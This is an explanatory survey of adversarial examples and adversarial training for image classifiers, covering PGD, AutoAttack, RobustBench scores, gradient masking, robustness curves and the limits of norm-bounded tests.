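# Measuring the correctness and robustness of adversarially trained classifiers beyond norm-bounded tests

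## Classifiers, adversarial examples and generative models

Adversarial training trains an image classifier to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. During training, an algorithm repeatedly searches for changes that make the network fail, and the network learns from the altered images. To evaluate the result, researchers usually alter each image in a fixed test set, within a set limit, using an attack such as PGD (projected gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the classifier's error). They then report robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. This measures resistance to small changes in a few thousand images. Classifiers in use encounter other images, altered in other ways, and researchers have proposed further measures to cover them.

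### Images, scores and boundaries

A computer represents a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image as a list of 784 brightness values, usually from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image has three values per pixel. An image classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns a score for each class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) write the classifier as a map D from images with entries in [0, 1] to vectors of c real numbers, where c is the number of classes. Many networks end with a softmax, a formula that keeps the same class highest but turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that people can read them as probabilities or as the network's confidence.

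Test accuracy is the share of correct predictions on labelled images that played no part in training. Five collections of images supply most of the experiments:

- MNIST: greyscale handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers): colour pictures of digits, 32 × 32 pixels, cropped from photographs of house numbers.
- CelebA: about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, with labels for 40 attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses.
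- CIFAR-10: colour pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers per image.
- ImageNet: photographs in 1,000 classes, which networks usually take in at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per image.

By the usual measure, accuracy, MNIST was solved long ago. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow and Gupta, 2019) cites networks with more than 99.7% accuracy on it.

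A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more for each class. The regions meet at the decision boundary, the set of inputs for which the two highest class scores tie. Moving an image across the boundary changes its predicted label, even if the change to the image is small. High test accuracy means that most test images lie on the correct side of the boundary, but it doesn't show how far from the boundary they are.

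### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a tiny change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. They took a correctly classified image x and searched for the smallest change r that made the network give x + r a wrong label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1. They found such a change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and people could hardly see the difference. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The term now covers any input chosen to make a classifier give a wrong label when people would still give the original one.

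Random noise causes far fewer errors than changes chosen to fool a classifier. For one small MNIST network, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy on the training images to zero with a typical chosen change of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused the same network no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images. About half of the digits were still classified correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. So an image can be surrounded by misclassified inputs that random sampling would almost never find.

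Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. The early guess had been that the networks were too irregular. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε can shift the score by ε × m × n by changing every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even if ε stays the same. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score moves by about 0.8 on an MNIST digit and by about 150 on an ImageNet photograph. Random noise has no such effect, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel in the sum.

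The one-step attack based on this argument computes the direction for each pixel once and moves every pixel by ε in that direction. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Shifting the pixels of an ImageNet photograph by the smallest step in an 8-bit image file changed the predicted label.

Adversarial examples remain an unsolved problem after more than a decade of work. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that a CIFAR-10 network trained without any defence classifies 94.78% of test images correctly, but its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the full range. Adversarially trained networks do much better, though Salvatore and colleagues judge that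 they are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

### How large is a change?

To say that a change is small, one needs a way of measuring it. Three measures dominate the literature, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them for the difference between an image x and its altered version x′:

- L0 is the number of pixels that differ.
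- L2 is straight-line distance: square the change in each pixel, add up the squares and take the root.
- L∞ is the largest change in any single pixel, however many pixels change.

People speak of all three as norms, although L0 is not one in the strict mathematical sense. They run on very different scales, and they do not even agree on which of two changes is the larger. For a 28 × 28 image:

| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
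|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A 5 × 5 patch from black to white | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| All 784 pixels by 0.3 | 784 | 8.4 | 0.3 |

The L2 distance of 8.4 is 0.3 times the square root of 784, the number of pixels. The patch is a smaller change than the faint alteration of the whole picture in L2, but more than three times as large in L∞. The gap between the two scales widens with the size of the image. A change of 8/255 to every value is an L2 distance of about 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and about 12 on ImageNet. Readers therefore need to know the norm, the dataset and the pixel scale to interpret a radius.

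The norm ball of radius ε around an image is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. An L∞ ball of radius 0.3 around a digit contains every image in which no pixel has changed by more than 0.3. The L2 ball of radius 8.4 around the same digit contains all of these images, but also some in which 70 pixels have flipped completely, enough to erase much of a thin digit. A classifier therefore should not be expected to give the same answer over that whole L2 ball.

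A linear classifier with two classes assigns an input x to a class by the sign of the score w·x + b. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an exact formula for the radius of the largest ball around x that does not cross the decision boundary. The radius is |w·x + b| divided by the ordinary length of w for changes measured by L2, or by the sum of the weights' absolute values for changes measured by L∞. If all 784 weights have the same absolute value, the L∞ radius is 28 times smaller than the L2 radius for the same image. No such formula exists for deep networks, so researchers have to search for the nearest error or prove that there is none within a given distance.

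A norm and a radius limit what an attacker may do. They are one part of a threat model, which states what changes a classifier must withstand and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goal may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. Capabilities are usually defined by a norm ball, but a malware writer, for example, may rewrite a program freely as long as it still does its damage. A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see the outputs.

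Threat models usually describe the worst case, which can be very different from the average case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it at once.

### Robustness at a single image

With a norm and a radius in hand one can define local robustness. In the version of Fijalkow and Gupta, a classifier C is ε-robust around an image y of category c if

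for every y′ with ‖y − y′‖ ≤ ε, C(y′) = c.

In words, every input in the ball gets the correct label. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use a slightly different condition, that every input in the neighbourhood gets the same label as the image at its centre. A network that labels an image of a 7 as a 1, and still does so under every small change, is locally robust at that image by their definition but does not meet the first condition. Their definition is also wider in one respect, since the neighbourhood may consist of brightened or shifted copies of the image instead of a norm ball.

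Either way, the property concerns a single image. Proving it at L∞ radius 0.3 for all 10,000 MNIST test digits would not cover the next digit somebody writes. Nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, so if the strokes of two digits differ anywhere, some pixel differs by close to 1. The new digit therefore lies outside the balls of radius 0.3 around the test digits. Proving the property for more images would hardly help. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that the space has too many dimensions for any finite set of neighbourhoods to cover, and that verifying even one takes considerable time.

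A test set supports a statistical inference. If a network is locally robust at 60% of 10,000 randomly chosen digits, it is probably locally robust at about 60% of further digits from the same source. This inference does not cover digits from other writers or another scanner.

No useful classifier can be robust at every possible input. As a picture of a 3 gradually fades into a picture of an 8, the classifier must change its label at some point, and the inputs just before and after that point are neighbours with different labels. Most possible inputs are also not pictures of anything. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident of a given class. The inputs they collected varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real images of a class vary in about 10 by the same measure. A robustness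 requirement on all inputs would therefore apply overwhelmingly to noise. Ideally, the requirement would cover all realistic images, but Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that there is generally no formal description of these.

### Generators

A generative model can substitute for that missing description. It learns from example images to produce new ones of the same kind. A generator is a generative model in the form of a function G that turns a random vector z, called the latent code, into an image G(z). The space of these vectors is the latent space. Drawing codes at random produces random images, so the generator defines a probability distribution over images that anyone can sample from.

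A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator makes images from random codes, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the real data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the two to counterfeiters and police. They also showed that moving in a straight line from one code to another can turn a 1 into a 5 through intermediate shapes, so small steps in the latent space (the space of codes) tend to make small changes to the image. They warned that the generator can collapse, mapping too many codes to the same image and losing the variety of the real data.

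An autoencoder learns to turn an image into a short code with its encoder and to rebuild the image from that code with its decoder. A plain autoencoder makes a poor generator because, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, the codes of real images can form clusters separated by large empty regions, and a code from an empty region decodes to something meaningless. The variational autoencoder, which *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced, maps each image to a small cloud of codes and is trained so that the clouds together fill a standard bell-shaped distribution. A code drawn from that distribution will then usually decode to a plausible image.

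Diffusion models start from an image of pure noise and remove the noise in many small steps, often adding a little randomness at each step. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) generated high-quality images with this method in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. The starting noise serves as the latent code, but it has as many numbers as the image itself, whereas a GAN that generates digits may need only 100.

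Testing a classifier on generated images also requires knowing what each image is meant to show. Generating images by class supplies this intended label in advance, so no person has to annotate them. In *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, Mirza and Osindero (2014) gave their generator 100 random numbers and the digit they wanted, and it produced a 784-pixel image of that digit. Fijalkow and Gupta instead define their measures with a separate generator for each class.

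### Which inputs, and which changes

Fijalkow and Gupta describe the ultimate aim as a classifier that gives the correct label to every real-life image of every category, under every perturbation of that image. This can't be checked directly, so evaluators must choose which inputs and which perturbations to consider. Robust accuracy under PGD uses the images in a test set and perturbations within a norm ball. Global correctness is the probability that a classifier gives the intended label to an image drawn at random from a generator. It replaces the test set with the generator's whole output and applies no perturbations to the generated images.

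## How adversarial training works and how it is scored

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as one formula:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for a change to the pixels. S is the set of changes an attacker may make, usually a norm ball. L is the loss, which grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on unaltered images. In the formula, the attacker picks the permitted change to each image that gives the highest loss, and the trainer looks for weights that keep the average of these losses low.

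If the formula's value were close to zero, the network would resist nearly every permitted change to nearly every image. Nobody can compute that value for a large network. The loss has many peaks within a ball, so a search may stop at one that is not the highest, and the average covers every image the data source could produce. Researchers therefore approximate the maximum with an attack and the average with a finite set of images, both in training and in scoring.

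### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues chose PGD as the attack. For an L∞ ball of radius ε around an image x, it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
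4. Project the result back into the ball: a pixel that has moved by more than ε returns to a distance of exactly ε from its original value. Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L)), where Π is the projection. For an L2 ball, the usual version moves a distance α along the gradient itself, and the projection moves any point outside the ball straight back towards x.

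Take an image of only two pixels, a and b, and a classifier that answers "positive" when the score 2a − b is above zero. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.5 the score is 0.7. To flip the label, an attacker has to lower the score, which means darkening a and brightening b. With an L∞ radius of 0.25 and a step of 0.1, and starting from the image itself to keep the sums simple, PGD goes through these points:

| Step | a | b | Score 2a − b |
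|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.75 | −0.05 |

The third step alone would give a = 0.3 and b = 0.8. Both pixels would then be 0.3 from their original values, so the projection moves them back to 0.35 and 0.75. The score is still below zero at these values, and the label flips.

No attack within an L2 radius of 0.25 can flip the prediction. The distance to the boundary is 0.7 divided by √5, the length of the weight vector (2, −1), which is about 0.313. The lowest score in the L2 ball is about 0.14. Whether the classifier is robust at this image therefore depends on the norm, even with the radius fixed at 0.25.

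A single step of 0.25 would have reached the same corner, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so PGD has to recompute it after each small step. PGD can also get stuck at a local maximum where the loss is relatively low. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses were nearly the same. The team conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher losses, but conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist.

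### The training loop

For each batch of training images, adversarial training runs PGD on every image against the current network, computes the loss on the attacked images, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Restarts are unnecessary because each image gets a new random start the next time it is used.

Danskin's theorem shows that adjusting the weights for an attacked image moves them in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, even though the worst change to the image may be different after the adjustment. The theorem assumes that the function is smooth and that the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training. They used 40 PGD steps of 0.01 within radius 0.3 for MNIST, and 7 steps of 2/255 within radius 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

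Much of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack, since every PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. With ten steps, a common choice for CIFAR-10, an update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Training on ImageNet's larger images often uses only three steps.

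Training against a one-step attack is risky because the network can remain vulnerable to stronger attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way at radius 12/255 classified 80.23% of unaltered images correctly, but 0% under a strong attack. Such a network has learned to withstand the change that the one-step attack produces, but it still makes errors elsewhere in the ball.

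Network size also affects whether adversarial training works. Mądry and colleagues found that a small MNIST network could learn to classify ordinary digits, but under PGD training it gave every image the same label. A decision boundary that avoids the whole ball around each data point is more complicated than one that separates only the points themselves, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

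Many later systems, including the current leader on CIFAR-10, use a variant of the loss known as TRADES. It takes the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and adds a penalty for any shift in the network's predicted probabilities under attack. The trainer sets the weight on the penalty to choose how much clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) to give up for robustness.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

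An attack that finds a misclassified point in the ball around a test image proves that the network is not robust at that image. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the network is robust there, because the attack may have missed it. The true robust accuracy on a test set is therefore at most the measured robust accuracy, and stronger attacks can only lower the estimate.

The figures that Mądry and colleagues published for their own networks illustrate this. On MNIST at radius 0.3, their network scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 95.6% under the one-step attack. Under PGD it scored 93.2% with 40 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. It scored 86.0% when they computed the changes on an ordinary network and transferred them. Depending on the attack, one could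 therefore report the same network's accuracy "under attack" at the same radius as 45.8%, 56.1% or 86.0%.

Accuracy under many-step PGD can also be much higher than accuracy under stronger attacks. The 2025 work on one-step training reports that one of its networks has 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under a stronger combination of attacks.

For a few networks, researchers can compare the upper bound with a proven lower bound. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, includes a small five-layer CIFAR-10 network whose developers proved it robust on 32.24% of the test images. The best attack leaves its accuracy at 32.64%, so that figure overstates the true robust accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. The tradeoff is a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. The networks at the top of the leaderboard have no such proof, so their scores remain upper bounds.

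The limited number of test images adds a second source of uncertainty, sampling error. With 10,000 images and a score near 74%, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.9 percentage points. With 1,000 images and a score near 62%, it is about ±3 points. These margins don't include errors that the attack failed to find.

### Gradient masking

A weak attack overestimates robustness most when the defence interferes with the gradient. Suppose the two-pixel classifier rounds a and b to the nearest 0.05 before computing 2a − b. Small changes to the input now usually make no difference to the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it started. The point at a = 0.35, b = 0.75 is still misclassified, but a random start would land in the misclassified corner only about once in 130 tries, so an evaluator who ran PGD a few times would probably report the classifier as robust. Researchers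 call this gradient masking. Rounding removes the information that PGD uses to find the boundary, but it doesn't move the boundary away from the image.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around it by computing the gradient as if there were no rounding. An attack tailored to a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

Randomness can mask gradients too. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) built CIFAR-10 classifiers without adversarial training. They added noise to each image, passed it through a frozen diffusion model and trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations. One version had 39.43% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 56% under AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that includes improved forms of PGD. The higher AutoAttack score should have raised suspicion. AutoAttack counts an image as correct only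 if the classifier gets it right under every attack in the set, so on the same images, accuracy under AutoAttack should not exceed accuracy under any one of those attacks. Yet accuracy under an improved form of PGD alone was 44.38%.

This can happen because each query draws new noise. The attacker follows a gradient that is partly random, and a change that works on one draw may fail on the next. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) tested a similar version with a reported AutoAttack score of 46.0%. Its accuracy fell to 17.3% under an attack that averages over the random draws.

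A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so if the black-box attack does more damage, the gradients are probably misleading. The testing framework in *Auto-ART* (2026) makes this comparison automatically before the main evaluation, with a difference of 0.15 as the threshold.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In the early years authors picked their own attacks, step sizes and numbers of steps, and could choose a weak attack without meaning to. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to take those choices away. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists:

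- Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss. This is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size as it goes.
- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong labels. Its loss depends on the ratios between gaps in the class scores, so a network cannot blunt the attack merely by multiplying all its scores by a large number.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, which tries out random square patches and looks only at the network's outputs. It needs no gradients, so it can expose networks that mask them.

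AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as correct only if all four fail. It is still the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of the field's reference benchmark.

That benchmark is RobustBench, which Croce, Hein and others set up because it was unclear which of the defences proposed in thousands of papers worked. It publishes each network's clean accuracy next to its AutoAttack score. Huang and colleagues explain that it excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation while classifying, because adaptive attacks often break them. RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks from outsiders and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found as "best known" robust accuracy.

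The list shows how much standard scoring changed. Four defences from 2019 and 2020, with clean accuracies between 89% and 94%, score below 1.5% under AutoAttack. Even so, AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. MeanSparse is an addition to a finished network that removes small variations in its internal features. It raised the AutoAttack score of the leading CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack then reduced the score to 73.10%, lower than without the addition. Another network on the CIFAR-10 list scored 71.07% before MeanSparse was added, 72.08% with it, and 68.94% under the adaptive attack. The apparent gain also disappeared for a MeanSparse network on RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. The "best known" column is therefore the one to use where it differs from the AutoAttack score.

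### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, the top-ranked network on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at L∞ radius 8/255 was one that Bartoldson and colleagues had trained two years earlier, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. It misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 test images without any attack, and AutoAttack makes it fail on another 1,997. A network trained by the 2017 method has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy on the same leaderboard. The top of the ranking has changed little since 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected all 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from this track, and the newest dated from 2024.

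Work outside the leaderboard has come close to the record and improved clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues reached 95.13% clean accuracy and 72.03% robust accuracy with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another.

On ImageNet the usual radius is 4/255, half as large, and the scores are lower still. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four adversarially trained networks on the same random sample of 1,000 images. The best is Swin-L, a large transformer, with 79.7% clean accuracy, 63.9% under 100 steps of PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network of about the same size, has 78.8%, 61.7% and 60.1%. For both networks, accuracy under PGD is less than two points higher than under AutoAttack, which suggests that PGD gives a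 reasonable first estimate when a network does not mask its gradients.

| Dataset and L∞ radius | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Trained by the 2017 method | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leader in April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Vision transformer, 2026 | 95.13% | 72.03% | Huang and colleagues |
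| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | Reznik and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |

Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. Ordinary networks reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, though the ImageNet record used extra training data. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related design and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The most robust networks have recently lost less than that average, but the ten best on CIFAR-10 still trail the best ordinary network by nearly six points. A robust score alone doesn't show this loss, which affects every image a deployed system classifies, attacked or not.

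### What raised the scores

Larger networks account for part of the progress, most visibly on ImageNet. In the comparison by Reznik and colleagues, AutoAttack accuracy is 42.2% for a network with 44.5 million weights, 49.7% at 86.6 million, and between 60.1% and 62.3% at nearly 200 million. The smallest network also had a shorter and simpler training schedule, so size does not explain the whole difference.

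On CIFAR-10, the bigger change came from training data. Adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which the loss on attacked training images keeps falling but accuracy on attacked test images eventually starts to drop. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a large network trains on each one hundreds of times. A diffusion model can supply millions of new labelled images.

On RobustBench, a network trained with 100 million synthetic images reached 66.10% robust accuracy in 2021. In 2023, a network with the same architecture reached 70.69% with half as many synthetic images, generated by a better diffusion model. Bartoldson and colleagues then used 300 million synthetic images, mixing one real image with every seven synthetic ones. They also trained a network on synthetic images alone, and it reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy on real test images.

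They wanted to know how to divide a computing budget between a larger network and more data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants set by the fit. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E does not. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The fit indicated that the previous record holder was too large for its amount of data. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the older network, which had 267 million.

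Huang and colleagues found a further use for the diffusion model. During adversarial training they also show it a lightly noised copy of the original image and record its internal activations, its representation of the image. An additional term in the loss then rewards the classifier for having similar activations when it sees the attacked image. The diffusion model itself stays fixed and plays no part once training is over, so the finished classifier runs no slower. On CIFAR-10 the addition lengthens training by about 4%. The next table gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, with and without it:

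| Network | Synthetic images | Without diffusion representations | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62% / 55.27% | 89.18% / 57.71% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% / 63.35% | 92.32% / 64.09% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% / 67.31% | 93.17% / 67.86% |
| Vision transformer | 50 million | 94.35% / 71.31% | 95.13% / 72.03% |

The representations improve robust accuracy in every row, but by 2.4 points without synthetic data and less than one point with it, so the two methods seem to provide some of the same benefit. Going from 1 million to 20 million synthetic images added about 4 points for the same network, though the run with 20 million also trained for six times as long.

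Exposure to noisy images alone does not explain the gain. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network that had learned to classify noisy images, robust accuracy with 1 million synthetic images dropped to 62.62%, lower than without any added term. On ImageNet, diffusion representations raised a mid-sized ConvNeXt's clean accuracy from 74.40% to 76.30% and its robust accuracy from 54.34% to 56.42%, with 4 million synthetic images used both with and without the representations.

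More data and computing power will probably not close the rest of the gap. Training the leading CIFAR-10 network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, which is close to their estimate of human accuracy on the same attacked images. They estimate that reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors available in 2024.

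## What one norm and one radius leave out

The best network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at L∞ radius 8/255. That score shows only that its accuracy is between 73.71% and its clean accuracy of 93.68% at 4/255, and between 0% and 73.71% at 12/255. The test also relies on the assumption that no change within 8/255 alters what the image shows, and it excludes all larger changes. Researchers have criticised both the single radius and the norm.

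### One radius or all of them

Suppose an evaluator finds, for every test image, the distance to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, and writes down zero if the classifier already gets the image itself wrong. The share of images with a distance of at most ε is the robust error at radius ε, which is 1 minus the robust accuracy. Plotting this share against every ε gives the robustness curve. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, define it as

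R(ε) = P( there is an x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y )

where (x, y) is a random image with its label, f is the classifier and d is the distance. At ε = 0 the curve gives the ordinary test error, and from there it can only stay level or rise.

Which of two classifiers has the lower robust error can depend on the radius. In a toy case from Risse and colleagues, both classifiers separate the data perfectly. The first has a smooth boundary that passes within ε of half the points and stays more than 2ε away from the rest. The second has a squiggly boundary that is between ε and 2ε away from every point. At radius ε, the first classifier has a robust error of 0.5 and the second has 0. At 2ε, the first still has 0.5, but the second has 1. An author who prefers either classifier can therefore pick a radius that makes it look far better. Risse and colleagues also proved that the ranking can reverse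 any number of times as the radius grows. For any two finite lists of radii with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one has lower robust error at every radius on the first list and the other does at every radius on the second.

They found crossings in real networks too. The table gives robust error on CIFAR-10, so lower is better:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
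|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Robust-loss training, which minimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Wide margins in several norms at once | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Of the four robust methods, adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. These were small networks with two convolutional layers, and even the best failed on 73% of images at 8/255, where the current leader fails on 26%. The errors were measured using PGD with a software library's standard settings, and a stronger attack might raise some error rates more than others. That could plausibly reverse the 5-point gap between adversarial and robust-loss training at 1/255, but it is less likely to account for the 19-point gap in the other direction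 at 8/255.

Rankings change less in other comparisons. *GREAT Score* (2023) reports a rank correlation of 0.9485 between AutoAttack rankings of CIFAR-10 networks at L2 radii of 0.3 and 0.7, where 1 means an identical order. These radii differ by a factor of about 2.3, while those in the table differ by a factor of eight. Testing at a single radius therefore seems adequate for ranking networks at nearby radii, but not for supporting claims about robustness in general.

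Testing at a single radius can also hide overfitting to that radius. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for MNIST networks trained to resist changes of up to 0.1, and the slope changed at about that radius. Training may have pushed the decision boundary just past the distance the evaluator would test. Plotting the curve makes such overfitting visible, though it can't prevent it.

Risse and colleagues surveyed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single radius, and only five examined a wide range. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) repeats the advice to report whole curves, arguing that they should be the basis of evaluation. It estimates them with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that causes an error. One search per image gives a result for every radius. Using a single radius per dataset is still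 common, however. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of whether language models can break published defences unaided, uses 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and describes these as standard values. RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet, so the standard radius differs between benchmarks.

### How far apart are the classes?

Whether a radius is small depends on the data. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest L∞ distance between two images of different classes in samples from several datasets. It was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a collection of German traffic signs.

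If two images with different labels are a distance D apart, the balls of radius D/2 around them touch, and no classifier can give both labels to the point where they meet. Perfect robustness therefore becomes impossible at a radius of about 0.44 on the MNIST sample, 34/255 on the CIFAR-10 sample and 9/255 on the traffic signs. The usual radius of 8/255 is far below the limit for CIFAR-10 but would almost reach the limit for the traffic signs.

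These limits are based only on images in the dataset. Risse and colleagues concluded from the MNIST figure that it is reasonable to require robustness at 0.3. But many possible images lie between two MNIST digits, and people may start to see a different digit well before the pixels match any image in the dataset.

### Same distance, different meaning

Norm-bounded tests use the norm ball to approximate the set of all changes that preserve an image's meaning, but this approximation fails in two ways.

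The ball leaves out large changes that don't alter what a picture shows. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that moving a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but a large one in any norm for most images. For example, shifting a white vertical stroke, two pixels wide and 20 high, by one pixel on a black background flips 40 pixels completely, an L∞ distance of 1 and an L2 distance of 6.3. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 is an L∞ change of more than three times the usual radius. Its L2 distance of 5.5 exceeds the 3.61 between the two closest images of different classes in the sample of Risse and colleagues.

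A large enough norm ball also includes changes that alter an image's meaning. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) altered an ImageNet photograph labelled "tennis ball" in two ways. The first change was nearly imperceptible and had an L2 size of 24.3. The second replaced the tennis ball with a strawberry and had an L2 size of only 23.2. Any L2 ball around the original that contains the first image also contains the second, so a network that is robust over the whole L2 ball must label the strawberry image "tennis ball". They concede that the example is ambiguous, since the photograph shows two objects.

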